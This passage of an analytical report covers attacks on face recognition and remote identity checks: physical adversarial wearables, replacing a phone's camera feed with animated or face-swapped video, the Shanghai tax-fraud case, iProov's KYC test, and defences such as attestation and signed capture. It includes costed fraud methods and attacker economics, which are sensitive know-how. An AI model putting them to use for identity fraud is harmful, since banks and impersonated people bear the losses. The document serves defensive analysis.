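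The survey *Physical Adversarial Attacks for Surveillance* (2023) describes other wearable designs with similar aims: Incognito, a face ornament by the Polish designer Ewa Nowak; Reflectacles, glasses that reflect or block the infrared light some cameras use; and a projector that casts another face onto the wearer's own. A buyer would need to know which detector and recognition model a product had defeated, and how recently, because newer software could detect faces behind Privacy Visor.

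One reliable match may be enough to lead police to a fugitive, whereas someone who objects to being tracked gains a little from every failed match because it leaves a less complete record of their movements. The face paint offers only modest help even to someone avoiding tracking. If a person passed 20 cameras and each had an 80% chance of recognising them, the operator would still get about 16 sightings, enough to reconstruct most of the route.

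The researchers who developed the paint argue that publishing it does little to help criminals, because anyone determined to hide can cover their face. This is convincing for an open street but less so for an airport, where, as Guetta and colleagues note, staff often ask people to remove hats and glasses before identification. Subtle make-up would be most useful there, but the security case against it is also strongest, because a wanted traveller could use it to avoid recognition and most other travellers have to prove their identity anyway.

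Defences involve the same conflict. Digitally replacing patterned masks restored recognition in more than half of the corridor frames, and it would work on peaceful protesters as well as fugitives. An operator can limit this by searching for fewer people or deleting unmatched faces, but those are choices about how to use the system, separate from making the model more robust.

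## Replacing the camera feed instead of fooling the lens

A fraudster who opens a bank account remotely usually owns the phone that takes the selfie. If they can make that phone send the bank a prepared video in place of the camera's picture, they don't have to wear a pattern or hold anything in front of the lens. In the scenario behind Mobile ID World's *MITRE ATLAS Adds iProov Camera-Injection Scenario Targeting Mobile KYC*, the attacker bypasses the physical camera entirely. (KYC stands for "know your customer", the identity checks that banks have to make.)

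### Why light, angle and distance stop mattering

Printing, lighting and the camera degrade a physical pattern, but an injected video reaches the app with the pixels the attacker chose. The app may still shrink or compress the video, but the attacker can test the effect of those steps beforehand on their own phone.

The video can also simply show the right person. The attacker may animate a photograph of the target or use a face swap, in which software replaces the fraudster's face with the target's while the fraudster moves. Such a video matches for the same reason that a good photograph does, without any optimisation. The main obstacles are the liveness check and any test of where the video came from. If the software finds the face every time, the earlier formula for deployability becomes

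D = P(feed accepted) × P(liveness passed | feed accepted) × P(match | accepted and live) × P(no one intervenes | match)

If the four factors have invented values of 0.9, 0.8, 0.95 and 0.9, D is 62%. If the bank then rejects nine in ten replaced feeds, the first factor falls to 0.1 and D falls to 7%, even if the liveness check and the face match don't change.

### Which systems accept a replaced feed

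*The Living Dead* (Wang, 2023), a conference talk on face checks in mobile apps, distinguishes checks run by an app from checks run by the phone's own system, such as Face ID. In a system check, the phone compares the faces and sends the app only the result. This can't prove a new customer's identity to a bank, because a fraudster's phone would correctly recognise the fraudster. The bank's app therefore takes its own pictures through the ordinary camera. Wang says games also use face checks to verify age, and dating apps use them to verify profiles.

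Built-in face unlock on someone else's phone is much harder to attack this way, because a thief can't normally install software on a locked phone. Face ID also signs its captures, and all but the weakest class of Android face unlock must protect the path from camera to decision.

A thief may be able to reach the owner's money without unlocking the stolen phone. If the bank lets customers register a new phone with a selfie, the thief can impersonate the owner from a different phone.

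Door terminals and street cameras belong to their operators, so an attacker would first have to break into the operator's equipment or network, which is possible with some products. Trend Micro's *Exploitable Flaws Found in Facial Recognition Devices* examined four access devices and explains that in traditional systems, the camera sends its picture to a remote service for processing. An intruder who controls that connection may be able to open the door without showing the camera a fake face.

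### The Shanghai tax case

The best-known injection case began in 2018. According to the South China Morning Post's *Chinese government-run facial recognition system hacked by tax fraudsters*, prosecutors in Shanghai charged two people, surnamed Wu and Zhou, with issuing fake tax invoices through a shell company. The pair had bought personal data and high-definition photographs on the black market and turned the photographs into videos of faces that nodded, blinked and opened their mouths. During the government platform's face check, a specially prepared phone sent a video instead of the camera feed. One suspect said "the mobile camera would not start".

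MITRE's *ATLAS* (2020), a catalogue that also includes MITRE's test of a commercial face service, gives a similar account under the title "Camera Hijack Attack on Facial Recognition System". None of the attack's listed steps involves computing a pattern. A MITRE fact sheet (2023) nevertheless cites the case as an "adversarial attack" with losses of over $77 million, and AVID (2023), a database of AI vulnerabilities, classifies it as an "Adversarial Example".

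The fact sheet's wording is defensible if "adversarial" means only that an adversary carried out the attack. But many readers will take it to mean an optimised input and conclude that such inputs have already cost a tax authority $77 million. A defender who believed this might pay for adversarial training or a patch detector. Neither would have stopped the Shanghai videos, which contained no adversarial pattern.

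The sum is also a doubtful measure of harm. Prosecutors valued the fake invoices at 500 million yuan, or $76.2 million. Biometric Update's *Hackers spoofed biometric authentication videos to steal millions in China* reported that the pair "allegedly netted" this amount, ATLAS states that they collected $77 million, and the fact sheet calls it a loss. But an invoice's value is neither the seller's income nor the unpaid tax. If clients paid 5% of an invoice's value and used it to avoid tax worth 10%, the pair would have earned about $3.8 million and the state would have lost about $7.6 million. The real percentages could be quite different, but clients are unlikely to have paid the full value of a fake invoice.

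The table compares the Shanghai case with four other ATLAS records about face checks.

| Case | Kind of event | Method | Computed pattern? | Amount in the record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shanghai tax platform, from 2018 | Crime | Animated photographs in place of the camera feed | No | $77 million |
| California unemployment benefits, 2020–2021 | Crime | Forged licences and selfies showing the fraudster in a wig | No | At least $3.4 million |
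| Kit for opening false accounts, 2024 | Product on sale to criminals | Fake documents and matching selfie videos | No | None |
| Commercial face identification service, 2020 | Test by MITRE | Printed patch | Yes | None |
| Mobile identity check, 2024 | Test by iProov | Face swap in place of the camera feed | No | None |

In these records, only MITRE's test used a computed pattern, so none of the money in the table is a documented loss from adversarial examples. The records are weak evidence that criminals never use such patterns, since one that worked might look like an ordinary match in a company's logs.

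### A test of a mobile identity check

iProov, a company that sells face verification, carried out the 2024 test in the table. ATLAS dates its record to November 2025, and iProov (2025) announced the publication on 17 December. The firm's testers collected identity data and pictures of their targets from online sources and made live face-swap videos. Mitchell (2025), in *MITRE flags deepfake KYC threat using face-swap tools*, reports that they sent such a video into a simulated account opening with a financial services app. The app accepted the feed, its liveness check raised no alarm, and the testers completed the process under a fictitious identity.

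The liveness check was a challenge-and-response test. Unlike a recording, a live face swap can respond to the test's requests, because a real person is making the movements. The phone also ran its normal operating system, so it might have passed a basic check for modified devices.

The published accounts don't name the app or give the number of attempts, so the test shows that this attack can work, but not how often. iProov has a commercial interest in the result, since it sells an alternative to the checks that failed. It called the finding "a critical, high-risk vulnerability" in its announcement. Publication in ATLAS makes the scenario easier for other companies to test, but it doesn't mean MITRE repeated the experiment.

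### Rising counts from a seller of defences

The most striking trend figures also come from iProov. According to Biometric Update's *Biometric injection attack surge spreads to iOS*, which summarises the firm's 2026 threat report, injection attacks rose by 741% in a year. On Apple's mobile devices, which fraudsters had previously found harder to use for this purpose, they rose by 1,151% between the second half of 2024 and the second half of 2025.

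A rise of 741% means 8.4 times as many attacks, and 1,151% means 12.5 times as many. Without the starting numbers, readers can't tell whether the second rise was from 8 attacks to 100 or from 8,000 to 100,000. The data come from iProov's own security centre and threat researchers, so the counts, which don't measure successful frauds, may also rise if the firm gains customers or improves its detectors. Every increase also helps iProov sell its products. Biometric Update, which co-publishes a buyer's guide to the market for detecting deepfakes and injection, expects that market to reach nearly $5 billion by 2027.

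Criminal cases are more reliable evidence that the fraud happens, but they don't show how often. Wang cites two young men who got past a Chinese bank's face recognition in 2019 and created 76 fake accounts. BTW Media's *How criminals used AI face apps to swindle users* describes convictions in Guangzhou for selling personal information that buyers could turn into fake face-recognition videos. In the California case, a court sentenced the man with the wigs to six years and nine months in prison for that fraud and another one.

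To check iProov's trend, a bank or regulator would have to publish how many remote applications it received, how many it later found to be false, and how many of those involved a replaced feed. Such figures are hard to find, and companies use different names for the same fraud. *Beyond 'deepfake'* (Singal, 2026) reports that the identity company Persona and researchers at the University at Buffalo published a taxonomy in September 2026 to give the industry a common language. Shared categories would make counts from different firms easier to compare, if the firms also published the totals behind their percentages.

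### Proving that a picture came from a camera

Defenders can check the device, the picture or the behaviour of the applicant.

**Attestation** checks the device and the app. The bank's server sends the phone a random number, and protected hardware in the phone returns a signed statement that includes this number and describes the state of the operating system and the app. The server can then refuse a simulated phone, a modified operating system or an altered copy of the app. The number is new each time, so an attacker can't reuse an old statement.

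A valid attestation statement proves only that the phone and app are genuine, not that light from a face reached the sensor. iProov's test succeeded on a phone with an ordinary operating system, so a bank also needs to know which camera source the app is using. Strict attestation can also exclude honest customers who have old or unusual phones.

**Signed capture** ties each picture to the device and the session:

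signature = Sign(key, H(picture), random number, time)

H is a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters even one pixel. The signing key stays in the phone's protected hardware, and the server checks the signature with a matching public key. The protection depends on where the phone signs, because an app that signs pictures after the operating system delivers them will also sign a replaced feed.

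A **secure camera path** prevents feed replacement by sending the sensor's data to protected memory that ordinary software can't change. Built-in face unlock can use such a path because the phone's maker controls every part of it. A bank's app usually depends on the ordinary camera path, which has to serve many apps. A browser check on a computer is even harder to protect, because the owner can install their own camera software and many computers have no comparable way to prove where a picture came from.

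**Server-side detection** needs no special hardware. Software can look for traces of a face swap, pictures that don't fit the phone model that supposedly took them, or the same background in many applications. It could have a good chance of catching someone who opens 76 accounts in a similar way, but a much smaller chance of catching someone who opens one.

False alarms limit how strict a detector can be. Suppose 100 of 100,000 applications are attacks, and the detector catches 90% of them but also flags 1% of honest applicants. It flags 90 attackers and 999 honest people, so about 8% of the flagged applications are attacks. A bank can send all of them to a reviewer, but it can't reject them outright. The World Economic Forum's *Unmasking Cybercrime* (2026) warns that attackers have more opportunities where identity checks are fully automated or unsupervised.

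### Standards for injected pictures

The certification schemes covered earlier test products against fakes held in front of a camera, so a product can pass and still accept a replaced feed. Three newer documents address this problem, and they differ in status.

| Document | Purpose | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| CEN/TS 18099 | European method for testing resistance to injection | Published in 2024 as a technical specification, which ranks below a full European standard |
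| ISO/IEC 25456 | International counterpart | Still "emerging" in April 2026, according to Biometric Update |
| NIST SP 800-63-4 | Digital identity guidelines for US federal agencies | Final since 2025 |

SP 800-63-4 calls for controls that increase confidence that a picture came from a real sensor. It sets requirements for identity services and is not a laboratory test of products. A supplier claiming to meet ISO/IEC 25456 may be referring to a draft, so a buyer should ask which version the laboratory used. A good result under CEN/TS 18099 applies only to the product the laboratory tested. A bank that adds the same software to its own app without attestation may get less protection.

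### What an optimised pattern would add

According to Wang's talk, a set of identity pictures cost $5 on the black market in 2023, software and lessons for making the videos cost $300, and a prepared phone cost $250. The table applies these prices to 76 identities, the number of fake accounts in the bank case, and compares the costs with those of two physical methods described earlier.

| Method | Reported cost | Cost for 76 targets |
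|---|---|---|
| Injected video | $550 once, then $5 per identity | $930, or about $12 each |
| Custom mask | About $2,000 each | $152,000 |
| Printed adversarial glasses | 22 cents and up to 4.4 hours of computing per pair | $17 and up to 334 hours |

Glasses have the cheapest materials, but those figures come from researchers who had full access to the recognition models. Many pairs might fail against a bank's hidden model. Injected video costs more to start with but works without any knowledge of the matching network. Some criminals could avoid the starting cost by hiring someone else. In 2021, Biometric Update cited online services that offered to defeat face checks for 30 to 250 yuan, about $5 to $38.

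A fraudster who can replace the feed could add an optimised pattern directly to the video, where printing would not degrade it. The pattern might help the video get past a liveness check or a face-swap detector. But if the video already succeeds 80% of the time without it, even a perfect pattern would only raise the success rate to 100%. Buying another stolen identity for $5 would often be a better investment. The pattern becomes more valuable if detectors improve and the feed remains easy to replace.

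### Whether attestation would push attackers back to the lens

A fraudster will probably choose the method with the highest expected profit per attempt, which is

p × V − c

where p is the chance of success, V is the value of an account and c is the cost of the attempt. If V is $500, an injected video that costs $5 and works half the time earns $245 on average. If attestation cuts its success rate to 2%, it earns $5. A fake shown to the camera that costs $10 and works 10% of the time would then earn $40, so the fraudster would have reason to switch.

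Attackers who make this switch would not necessarily use computed patterns. A fraudster could play the same face-swap video on a screen in front of a genuine phone, which would pass attestation because its camera took the picture. Depth sensors easily detect a flat screen, but many apps can use only the ordinary camera. Simple masks also still work on some equipment. According to the OECD's *Chinese Employees Bypass AI Facial Recognition Attendance System Using Printed Masks* (2025), local government employees in Wenzhou wore printed pictures of absent colleagues' faces to clock in for them.

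The man with the wigs used an even simpler method, putting his own photograph on forged licences so that his selfie was a live picture of the person on the document. At least 180 false claims were submitted this way, and the authorities approved dozens. Because the fraud depended on the forged document, attestation, a liveness check and face matching would not have stopped it. The selfie was a genuine picture of a living person whose face matched the licence.

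Computed accessories would become more useful if a bank also blocked that route, for example by comparing the selfie with the photograph in a passport's chip. The fraudster would then have to use a genuine phone, pass as a living face, and get the software to match their face to a particular other person's. Patterned glasses or a 3D-printed patch might make this possible, but so might a good mask, and the fraudster could also look for a bank with weaker checks.
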